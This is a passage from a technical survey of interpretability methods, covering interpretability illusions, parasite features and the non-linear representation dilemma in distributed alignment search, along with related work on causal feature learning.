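The second activation is now 1, and the output changes. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected direction and the effect from the dormant one. If v makes an angle θ with the first axis, the second activation moves by

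$$(d_s - d_b)\cos\theta\,\sin\theta$$

where $d_b$ and $d_s$ are the first activation's values on base and source. This is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and largest at 45, so a search that is rewarded for changing the output will favour an equal mixture.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The source had the first two names in the opposite order, and the patch was meant to transfer only the position of the answer, so that the model would predict "John". They trained one direction in an MLP layer between the attention heads that compute the position and the name movers that use it. Earlier research had found that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Its 3,072 activations affect the rest of the model only through 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation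 space have no effect on later layers. For comparison, they trained another direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

The table shows the average percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and how often the model switched to the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

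| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answer switched |
|---|---|---|
| whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

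In the MLP layer, the effect mostly disappears when the disconnected part is removed or when the patch replaces the whole layer. In the residual stream, the effect survives both changes. The trained direction there also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects which name the name movers attend to, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions. Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream safer in general because everything that earlier layers contribute at a word position passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

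The test used new names, objects and sentence templates, so the MLP direction is more than an accident of the training sentences. When the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect, which shows that a search can succeed in a layer that has learned nothing.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching along a trained direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not once Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction. This may explain why, as others had found, a small change to the weights of one layer can edit a fact even when that layer doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit closely resembles a patch along one direction, so it too can work by activating a dormant pathway.

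### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include some of the inventors of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". Inputs make a layer's activations vary in certain directions, and the later layers ignore certain others (their null space). Training does not force these two sets of directions to be orthogonal, so a direction that faithfully represents a variable will usually have a component that the later layers ignore. They argue that finding such a component is therefore not evidence of a mistake. In their view, Makelov and colleagues discovered facts about the geometry of representations that a good method ought to reveal.

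They support this with a toy network from the original paper. It turns a number x into three activations, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. Makelov and colleagues treat the third activation as the true carrier of x, the first as disconnected and the second as dormant. If we patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction that weights the first two activations equally, the activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5, the same as if we had overwritten the third activation with 5.

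Wu and colleagues apply the test from the GPT-2 experiment to the third activation. Removing the part that the output ignores shrinks its direction from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). The patch formula requires a vector of length 1, and when this one is rescaled to that length, the output is 5, so the third activation passes. Without rescaling, the output is 1.8, and the test seems to reject the one direction that everyone accepts. The supposedly illusory mixture also passes with rescaling, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and removing the ignored part from any other direction leaves that one. Without rescaling, the third activation keeps 20% of its effect and the mixture keeps 40%. The test can't separate the two in this network either way, but GPT-2's MLP layer doesn't have this problem because it responds to hundreds of directions.

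The network supports their general point better than their calculation does. We can describe the same three activations along the perpendicular directions (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 1). Along (1, 1, 0), the activations carry x to the output. Along (1, −1, 2), they vary with x but do not affect the output, and along (−1, 1, 1), they are always 0. The mixture now looks like the true carrier, and the third activation looks like the illusion, because its direction combines the one that does not affect the output with the one where the activations are always 0. Makelov and colleagues agree that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, but argue that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

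A defender of the MLP direction can also describe the layer as containing two copies of the variable that cancel. In the example with two activations, (1, 1) and (1, −1) both distinguish the inputs, and the later layers respond to the difference between them, which is always zero. The patch changes only one copy, so the two no longer cancel. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, which copies its input in more than one way. Makelov and colleagues find this description implausible for GPT-2 because they expect such pairs in every MLP layer between two components that communicate a variable.

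Wu and colleagues' other criticisms concern the experiments.

- A patch that switches 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything, especially since the search reached about 85% in the language model Alpaca on a reasoning task.
- The percentage in the table can be large when nothing important changes. If a model prefers the right name by 50.5% to 49.5% and a patch makes this 50.25% to 49.75%, the logit difference falls by half.
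- In the experiment on facts, each direction was trained on a single pair of prompts. It only had to return the source's answer, which is a trivial high-level model, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The last objection is strong. The second is weaker here, because GPT-2 normally prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing the log-odds by 46.7% would still leave it preferring that name by about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components share this task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

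The two groups hardly disagree about the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They also found that no single attention head in that layer of the model allowed a successful swap, but the combined output of its heads reached 48%. The method can therefore find variables that are spread over several components. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of Makelov's paper.

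Wu and colleagues are right that overlap with the null space doesn't make a direction unfaithful. But a direction is faithful only if the rest of the network uses what it represents. Replacing the whole MLP layer transfers everything the layer normally conveys about position, yet this didn't move the answer towards the source's. The trained direction therefore doesn't show how GPT-2 passes on the position, whether we call it an illusion or half of a cancelling pair.

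### When gender controls the verb

Sutter and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise without a null space or a dormant direction. English verbs agree with their subjects in number, so "the key next to the counter" takes "is" and "the keys next to the counter" takes "are". A made-up rule could instead make the verb depend on the subject's gender, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent model doesn't follow this rule, so a search for a variable that links gender to the verb should fail.

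Their thought experiment adds one neuron to a model that gets agreement right. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. Suppose the layer also has a direction for number, with −1 for singular and 1 for plural, and the model writes "are" whenever the number value is positive. In the coordinates (gender, number), "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1).

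An alignment map could re-express these as gender and *number minus gender*, which together determine the original pair. For "the man", the new coordinates are −1 and 0. Swapping in the gender of "the woman" makes them 1 and 0, which translates back to (1, 1), and the model outputs "are". Because the swap keeps the difference fixed, the number changes with the gender, just as the wrong description of the addition layer made the digits change with the carry.

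The result, (1, 1), is the model's ordinary activation for "the women", so a search for unnatural activations would not flag it, even though no sentence about one man or one woman produces it. The dormant direction, by contrast, is never active on normal inputs.

### Definitions and a theorem

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature and define it using two kinds of direction. Let f(x) be 1 or 0 depending on a property of the input, such as the subject's gender.

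- A *discriminative direction* separates the two kinds of input. All activations with f(x) = 1 have a value above some threshold $\delta_D$ along it, and all those with f(x) = 0 have a value below $-\delta_D$.
- A *steering direction* controls the output. Whenever the value along it exceeds a threshold $\delta_S$, the network gives the output that the high-level model assigns to 1, and whenever it is below $-\delta_S$, the output for 0.

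A map finds a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move activations along the steering direction even though the two directions are causally independent in the network. "Causally independent" is not formally defined here, but Sutter and colleagues think it is usually enough that either the directions concern unrelated concepts or moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect the boundary between outputs on the steering direction.

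Their theorem says when some invertible linear map will link two such directions and pass every interchange test. Swapping one coordinate under an invertible linear map has the form

$$\tilde h = h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,w, \qquad r \cdot w = 1$$

The map reads from the two runs along the vector r and writes into the base along w. Under a rotation, r and w are the same vector, but in a general linear map they can point in different directions. We can build a parasite by setting r to the discriminative direction and choosing w so that each unit read moves the activation by κ along the steering direction. If the two directions aren't parallel, κ can be any number.

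The theorem assumes that a steering direction and a discriminative direction exist, and that the two kinds of input are far enough apart. The last assumption follows from what the swap has to do. If base and source are of different kinds, they lie more than $2\delta_D$ apart along r, and the swap must carry even the most distant base past the steering threshold. If they are of the same kind, they differ by at most some spread, $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$, and the swap must not carry the base across a threshold. Let $\varepsilon_{\max}$ be the largest distance of any normal activation from zero along the steering direction, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ the smallest distance of any from a threshold. Then κ must satisfy

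$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S}{2\,\delta_D} < \kappa < \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}}$$

and the assumption is that the left side is smaller than the right, which leaves room for such a κ.

For example, suppose one kind of input lies between 1.1 and 1.3 along the discriminative direction and the other lies between −1.3 and −1.1. Then $\delta_D$ can be 1, and the spread is 0.2. Let all normal activations lie within 0.1 of zero along the steering direction, and let the output switch at 0.5. The limits for κ are then 0.3 and 2, so κ = 1 works. This calculation does not depend on what the two directions mean.

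The proof also assumes that the network's output matches the high-level model's when nobody intervenes. This holds for addition but not for the made-up gender rule, which requires a plural verb after "the woman", where the network writes "is". A swap between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the verb stays singular.

A rotation can't amplify what it reads, so the corresponding theorem has stricter conditions. The discriminative threshold must exceed $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_S$, and the spreads of each kind of input along the two directions must add up to less than twice $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. The example above meets both. If the output switched at 1.5 instead of 0.5, a general linear map could still find a parasite by choosing a larger κ, but the condition for rotations would fail, because 1 is less than 1.6. (The printed proof rotates towards the difference of the two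 directions, which pushes the output the wrong way under the paper's own definition. Using their sum repairs it, and the conditions stay the same.)

### Parasites in trained models

To look for parasites in real models, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation vector, then applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates. The intervention swaps the first of the two resulting coordinates.

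They first tried the rule about gender in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They trained on 400 pairs of sentences and tested on 50 others, measuring how much the patch shifted the odds of a singular versus a plural verb. A rotation had some effect, but the more flexible map gave strong control in many layers. In Qwen2-1.5B, the patch at the best layer shifted the odds by a factor of about 17 with the flexible map and about 8 with a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium the two did about equally well, with factors of about 12 and 13, which may mean that rotations find parasites there too.

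A second invented rule linked topic to sentiment. Llama-3.1-8B had to name the sentiment of sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", and the search learned to make entertainment count as positive and food as negative. On sentences made from words that weren't in the training set, swapping the topic made the desired label about 37 times more probable relative to the other. So the held-out test, which distributed alignment search relies on, didn't expose this invented rule either.

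These rules are harmless because no researcher would propose them. The carry is a more serious case, because *MIB* had proposed it as a plausible variable and rotations had failed to find it in the same Llama model. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested it on 1,000 others. The map strongly controlled the carry, most of all at layer 20, which they then examined in three ways.

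Sutter and colleagues moved randomly chosen sums to points all over the plane formed by the map's first two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed two clusters along one diagonal, both in a region where the answer stayed correct. To raise or lower the answer by 10, the researchers had to move a sum along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. The plane for the rule about gender looked the same. But for ordinary number agreement in Pythia-1B, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones, so the direction that separated the inputs could also steer the output.

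They retrained the map so that changing the carry would raise or lower the answer by 1, then by 2, and so on up to 9. Each of these maps succeeded on at least 96.6% of tests. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 3, yet the search found one, so it would probably have found a carry worth 10 even if the network didn't have one. This doesn't prove that the original map was parasitic, because a real carry variable would have passed the same test.

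Ablating the plane by setting both of its coordinates to zero lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Ablating random planes gave an average accuracy of 99.12%. If the later layers got the carry only from this plane, the ablation would have given every sum the same carry, and either the sums with a carry or those without would have come out wrong.

Sutter and colleagues treat the ablation as strong evidence but not proof, since language models can compensate for components researchers remove. A second copy of the carry elsewhere in the layer would have the same effect. The plane of outputs is better evidence because it shows that the normal difference between sums with and without a carry doesn't by itself raise or lower the answer.

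The case for independence is also weaker for the carry than for gender. Gender and verb number are unrelated in English, whereas a carry adds 10 to the answer. The network may have already added the carry to the tens digit by layer 20, which would fit all three results. The layer would then still contain a trace of the carry and a direction that changes the answer, but the two would no longer be connected. Sutter and colleagues note that the network may instead represent the carry in a non-linear form that their map can't express.

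### What a high score establishes

When a linear map scores well on new pairs, we learn two facts about the network. The swapped coordinates contain enough information about the source for the swap to produce the right output, and the later layers would give the predicted output if something moved the activations as the swap does. The second fact is enough for someone who only wants to control the network's behaviour.

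Neither fact implies that the activations move that way in a normal run. Going from "the man" to "the woman" changes the activation by (2, 0), while the swap changes it by (2, 2). Only the second entry affects the verb, and the change in that entry came from the map. If the network used the variable, the change between the two phrases would already include the part that alters the output. This comparison is difficult for the carry because no two sums differ only in the carry.

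Sutter and colleagues regard the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found as a special case of parasite features, and parasite features as a form of the pernicious divergence that Grant and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues' reply is harder to apply to parasites like the one for gender, because the objection there is that the network doesn't follow the rule, not that a direction overlaps with a null space.

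Allowing only rotations makes misleading directions rarer, but the one in GPT-2's MLP layer came from a rotation. A rotation can also miss a variable whose values the network reads along one direction and writes along another. The 65% that *MIB* reported for the carry in Llama-3.1 is therefore weak evidence that the variable is absent, and the flexible map's much better score is weak evidence that it is present. If arbitrary non-linear maps are allowed, the score is not even weak evidence.

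## How many high-level models can pass the same interventions?

A non-linear map can find a variable in a layer that hasn't computed it. For example, a network could take two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and output their XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first layer could just copy the inputs, so that h = (A, B), with the later layers computing the XOR.

Under the identity map, this layer holds A and B. Another map swaps the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) and leaves every other point fixed. This map is invertible because applying it twice restores every point.

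| Input and activations (A, B) | New coordinates | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The second new coordinate is the answer, A XOR B. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, swapping that coordinate changes the base's new coordinates from (1, 1) to (1, 0). These map back to the activations (1, 1), for which the network outputs 0, the source's answer. The swap produces the source's answer for all 16 pairs of base and source. A high-level model in which the first layer already holds the answer therefore scores 100%, and so does one in which that layer holds only the inputs. The map itself computes the XOR, which a linear map can't do because XOR isn't a linear function of A and B.

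### Any algorithm in any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that this is possible in general. If the alignment map may be any invertible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer is injective, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same activations.
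- For every possible output, each layer has some activation vector that makes the later layers produce it.
- The network has enough layers and activations to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps in which the new values come from runs on real inputs, including runs that themselves contain swaps.

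We can illustrate the proof by numbering all two-digit sums, so that 17 + 25 is number 1, 30 + 47 is number 2, and so on. Suppose we want to find the carry in a layer that we describe with two coordinates, one for the carry and one for everything else.

1. *Recode the natural activations.* The map sends the activations for sum number n to (n, n). Each coordinate now identifies the whole sum, so we can look up the carry from the first coordinate alone.
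2. *Swap.* With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the coordinates change from (1, 1) to (2, 1). No sum has two different numbers, so this combination doesn't yet stand for any activation vector.
3. *Choose where it leads.* The high-level model predicts 32. We pick an activation vector for which the later layers output 32 and let (2, 1) stand for it.

The third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists. Small enough changes to it leave the answer at 32, so there are uncountably many such vectors. Each of the countably many combinations can therefore have its own vector, and the map stays invertible. For algorithms with several variables, the proof repeats these steps layer by layer and uses the spare coordinate to preserve information that the swaps would otherwise erase.

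These steps don't depend on what a carry is. For example, an algorithm could have a variable for whether the first number is prime, and output the correct sum if the variable's value is right for that number and 0 if it is wrong. Without interventions, it always adds correctly. Swapping in the value from 30 + 47 should change the answer to 17 + 25 to 0, because 17 is prime and 30 isn't. So we let (2, 1) stand for a vector that produces 0, and this algorithm passes too.

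### Why injectivity matters

The map can only use information that the layer still contains. If a layer held only the final sum, 17 + 25 and 30 + 12 would produce the same activations, though only the first has a carry. Patching the carry value from either one into 10 + 20 would then give the same output, but the high-level model predicts 40 when the value comes from 17 + 25 and 30 when it comes from 30 + 12, so no map could match both predictions.

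An injective layer gives different inputs different activations, so it always contains enough information to compute any variable of any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights is injective with probability one, if we ignore rounding. For two inputs to collide, some weight would have to take one exact value out of a continuous range. Training can destroy injectivity, but in a small trained network they found no collisions among 1,280,000 inputs in any of ten repetitions.

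The assumption that the network solves the task matters only when nobody intervenes or when base and source are the same input. In every other case, the swap creates a new combination, even if both inputs have the same value of the variable, and the map can send that combination to the right answer. A network that can't do the task at all could therefore score close to 100%.

### Aligning algorithms with untrained networks

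Sutter and colleagues tested this using reversible neural networks as alignment maps, which can represent complicated functions and are always easy to invert. The first task was hierarchical equality, this time with lists of four numbers in place of shapes, and the network they studied had three layers of 16 activations. For the algorithm that checks both pairs separately, linear maps did markedly worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original work on distributed alignment search. With the reversible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. When the studied network's weights were still random, the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy on this task, which has only two possible answers.

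No map scored much above 50% on one algorithm, which copies the first list into a variable and does everything else in a single step. The network's activations were all distinct, so the information was still there, but the activations for inputs that agreed on both equalities had moved very close together, which makes them hard to tell apart. The reversible map exceeded 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but stayed below 55% when there were 1,280,000. A perfect map exists according to the theorem, but a map of limited size may be unable to express it.

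The second task was completing a sentence with the recipient's name. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learn the task. Reversible maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the accuracy was 100% when the weights were random. For the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to perfect only once training was complete.

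The clearest evidence comes from networks trained to follow a known algorithm. Sutter and colleagues used the task of computing "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are each true if two lists of numbers are equal. One algorithm first computes "P and Q" and "Q and R", while the other computes "P or R" and combines it with Q. In a network trained to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, linear maps at that layer scored about 100% for the right algorithm and 75% for the wrong one. In a network trained on the second algorithm, the scores were about 100% and 65%. With reversible maps, the wrong algorithm did as well as the right one, or almost as well.

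This shows that expressive maps can erase a real difference. It is weaker evidence that linear maps would find the right algorithm elsewhere, because training placed the variables in particular activations, where linear maps can easily pick them out.

### Why do such maps generalise?

The map in the proof is a lookup table with an entry for every combination of inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this extreme overfitting and point out that the theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Yet their trained maps also worked on sentences that weren't in the training data, which Sutter and colleagues leave to future work to explain.

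A further experiment suggests that the map for the random network succeeded in the main tests by relying on names it had seen in training. In those tests, the training and test sentences differed but used the same names. When the test sentences contained only new names, the map for the random network failed. For the fully trained network, the reversible map was still perfect and the linear map did fairly well.

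A randomly initialized transformer's activations depend on the words in its input, even though it doesn't compute who gives something to whom. A reversible map can learn the task itself by learning how each name in its training data affects the activations, computing which name comes next, and writing a vector that produces that name. Such a map would work on new sentences with the same names, but not on new names. Sutter and colleagues suspect that even linear maps, which sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, do something similar.

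Testing on new names exposed a false alignment that testing on new sentences had missed. But it can't replace the other checks, because the linear search for parasite features found an invented rule linking topic to sentiment that also held up on new words.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The theorem shows that too many alignments exist if maps are unrestricted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, allow much less freedom and still find many. Their networks are small enough that they can go through the candidate explanations one by one. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they explain it using two strategies.

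One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. This means testing every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. A circuit passes if it still computes XOR without error. The next step is to look for a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fits each neuron in the circuit, starting at the inputs. A gate fits if some threshold separates the activations that should count as 1 from those that should count as 0. This search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in all.

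One approach is to choose a formula for XOR and then search the network for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. An alignment between the formula and the neurons passes if its interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. This accuracy is computed over all pairs of inputs, so it has no sampling error. Two formulas were tested. One combines "A or B" with "not both", and the other combines "B but not A" with "A but not B". Both passed, with 159 passing alignments in total.

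Some of this variety is only a matter of labels. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all the results of the second strategy. Of 56 formulas, four pass, with 12 alignments in total. But the first two formulas are

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

The second formula has "A and B" and "A or B" where the first has their negations, and both formulas use the same neurons. They differ only in which activations we call 1, which matters no more than a variable's sign. The other two formulas are related in the same way, so six alignments remain. These still differ in which neuron holds "A or B" and in whether the network takes a redundant step.

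Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, since the search left out circuits that kept 70% or more of the network. The circuits might also have been different if neurons had been replaced with another value, since removing a neuron in effect sets its contribution to zero.

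Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates, presumably because it leaves less spare capacity for duplicates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They can't enumerate explanations for a language model, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should explain why.

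### Four replies

Researchers could restrict the map to linear functions, on the theory that networks encode variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear codes. But Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, since a circle lies in a plane and a linear map can swap the whole plane between two runs.

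Alignment maps can be restricted beyond linearity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that these maps aren't unique even for a given pair of models, and uses linear maps that can't lengthen any vector. This limit would make it harder for a map to amplify a weak signal until it changes the output.

Any restriction of this kind is an assumption about how the network encodes information, and a high score under that assumption doesn't confirm it. The restriction may also hide variables that are there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers then check whether the pathway is spurious.

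Requiring the map to generalise can help, as the test with new names shows. How much it helps depends on what changes between training and testing, and on how much of the task the map could have learned.

A researcher might **accept the simplest map** that reaches a given accuracy, but nobody has a principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. The same question arose about probes, since a powerful probe can compute a property itself instead of reading it from the activations. Researchers proposed checking how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring description length. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never settled. Méloux and colleagues have a similar objection to preferring the smallest circuit, and ask whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. In their experiments, simplicity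 didn't single out one explanation.

One response is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary if an explanation only has to predict or control behaviour. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give the same predictions. This is a good answer for someone who wants to make a network produce a certain output, but it is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know whether a network adds by carrying, because an algorithm that checks for prime numbers can pass the same kind of test.

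### The comparison with causal representation learning

Causal representation learning faces the same problem, because any invertible transformation of the latent variables fits observational data equally well. Its theorems remove this ambiguity by restricting the mixing function or adding interventions. Méloux and colleagues note the parallel and doubt that the constraints needed for uniqueness are realistic.

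Restricting the alignment map corresponds to restricting the mixing function. Smoothness, which many of the theorems assume, is too weak a restriction here. The map in the proof can send neighbouring points far apart, but a smooth invertible map could replace it on any finite set of inputs, because in two or more dimensions such maps can move any finite set of points to any other set of the same size.

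Adding interventions is harder to carry over to interchange experiments. In the theorems, the interventions don't depend on the analyst's hypothesis, and every candidate description must explain the same data. In an interchange experiment, the alignment map determines what each patch writes into the network. A researcher who tests two maps on the same input pairs therefore makes two different sets of patches and scores each map only on its own set. Both maps can score 100% even if they are never tested on the same patch.

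The definition of abstraction doesn't prevent this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction of one model also holds for any invertible re-description of that model. This is desirable when the re-description only rotates the activations, but it also applies when the re-description itself performs the computation.

### Why more patches of the same kind don't help

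New pairs of inputs can refute a particular trained map, as the new names did, but they can't refute the claim that some invertible map aligns the algorithm with the network, because the map in the theorem gives the predicted output for every pair. The small XOR networks have no new pairs to try, since the accuracy of 100% already covers all of them.

In the network that copies its inputs, even testing both maps on the same patches can't show which is right, no matter how many patches are used. Every swap under either map produces one of the four natural states, and for each of these states both high-level models predict the network's actual output. For example, the activations (1, 1) mean "A and B are both 1" under the first map and "A is 1 and the answer is 0" under the second. Both predict an output of 0. To choose between them, the researcher has to decide whether a map that exchanges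 two states is describing the layer or doing part of the computation for it.

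## Which families of interventions would suffice?

The patches in an interchange experiment depend on the alignment map, but some other interventions don't. A researcher can set the activations to chosen values, add chosen amounts to them, or change the input in a controlled way, and every hypothesis then has to explain the same results. Theorems exist for all three kinds of intervention, although most were written for pictures, neurons or physical simulations.

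### Grouping states by their effects

Causal feature learning builds a high-level variable by grouping low-level states that have the same effect when someone sets them. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) developed it in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* for pictures that influence a behaviour T. In their example, a horizontal bar in the picture makes T more likely. A hidden cause, when on, also makes T more likely and adds a vertical bar to the picture. The vertical bar therefore predicts T, but adding one by hand doesn't change the probability of T.

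Suppose the probability of T is 0.1 at baseline and rises by 0.4 if there is a horizontal bar and by 0.3 if the hidden cause is on, which it is half the time.

| The picture contains | Probability of T if she finds the picture | Probability of T if she makes the picture |
|---|---|---|
| neither bar | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

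The middle column sorts pictures into four observational classes and the last column into two causal classes. The visual cause of T is the variable whose value is a picture's causal class, in this case whether the picture has a horizontal bar.

Here each causal class is a union of observational classes. By the causal coarsening theorem, this holds for all probability distributions that produce a given set of observational classes, except a set of measure zero. An experimenter can therefore sort the pictures by observation, test one picture from each class, and merge the classes that have the same effect. This example takes four experiments, however many pictures there are. Exceptions require a coincidence in the probabilities. For example, if the hidden cause also added 0.4, pictures with only a vertical bar and pictures with only a horizontal bar would both be associated with a probability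 of 0.5 and fall into one observational class, although making them would give 0.3 and 0.7. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by sorting their values into bins.

If the researcher sets all of a layer's activations, h, and no connection bypasses that layer, there is no equivalent of the hidden cause. The output depends only on h, whether the network computed h or she set it, so the two kinds of class coincide and she needs no theorem to relate them.

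When we intervene on only part of a layer, the other activations can act as hidden causes, and the theorem gives little reassurance here. Suppose two activations are both copies of an input A, which is 1 a quarter of the time, and the network outputs 1 if they differ. In normal runs the output is always 0, so both values of the first activation belong to one observational class. But setting that activation to 0 produces an output of 1 in 25% of runs, and setting it to 1 does so in 75%. The rule fails because the two values have different effects despite sharing a class. The theorem holds for "almost all" distributions, but that doesn't exclude this case, because a deterministic network has only probabilities of 0 and 1, and such distributions have measure zero.

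### What the groups leave out

Suppose a network outputs $z_1$ AND $z_2$, and a researcher sets the layer that encodes both variables to each of its four states, then groups the states by output. The states (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) give 0 and form one class, while (1, 1) gives 1 and forms the other. This grouping recovers the gate's output but not its two inputs. The same is true of any deterministic network, because each class of whole-layer states corresponds to exactly one output value.

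Unlike total cholesterol, such a variable is never ambiguous for the chosen output, because all the states in a class have the same effect on that output. It may still be ambiguous for other outputs.

More outputs give finer classes. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015) groups causes and effects at the same time. In its simulation of 100 neurons, a horizontal bar sets off a pulse of activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar sets off a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. From 10,000 pictures and the responses to them, the algorithm recovered four kinds of picture (neither bar, horizontal only, vertical only, both) and the four matching kinds of response. It ignored a strong rhythm, unrelated to the pictures, in half of the neurons.

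A researcher can likewise record several outputs, or all the later activations. Recording $z_1$ OR $z_2$ along with the gate's output would still leave (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the same class, but recording both $z_1$ and $z_2$ along with it would separate all four states. Even these four classes don't determine two variables, because four states can be arranged as two binary variables in three ways: $z_1$ with $z_2$, $z_1$ with their XOR, or $z_2$ with their XOR. All three arrangements give the same classes, so the researcher still can't tell whether the layer holds the inputs or the answer.

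Changing one variable also requires knowing the others. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on the visual cause as a change to the picture that gives the cause a new value but keeps the other information relevant to T, such as the vertical bar, the same. They trained a network to find the most similar picture with the other effect, and hoped that similarity would preserve the rest. The network failed on almost 40% of pictures at first and on 6% after twenty rounds of checking its attempts against the true effects.

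### Shifting the activations

Targeted causal reduction uses interventions that shift variables instead of setting them to chosen values. In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023), Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve start from a simulation with many variables and one known target, Y. They add random amounts to the other variables and look for a small model in which one or more high-level causes explain how Y responds. For each cause, the method learns one map that computes the cause from the low-level variables and another that translates a set of low-level shifts into a single shift of the cause.

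The two maps can be quite different. In the chain $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to X_4$, where $X_4$ is the target and each variable adds its full value to the next, only $X_3$ is a direct cause of the target. But the map for shifts weights $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ equally, because adding 1 to any of them adds 1 to $X_3$.

Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution with one cause is unique up to a constant factor if

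- the low-level model is linear, with Gaussian noise in every variable,
- the target doesn't influence the variables that she shifts, and
- she has unshifted runs and at least as many linearly independent shifts as there are shifted variables, or draws the shifts from a continuous distribution around zero.

The last condition is easy to meet in a network, since a layer with 4,096 activations needs only 4,096 different shifts. But a network has no noise of its own, so the theorem applies only by analogy. Variation between inputs serves as the noise in the activations, and a little artificial noise is added to the output.

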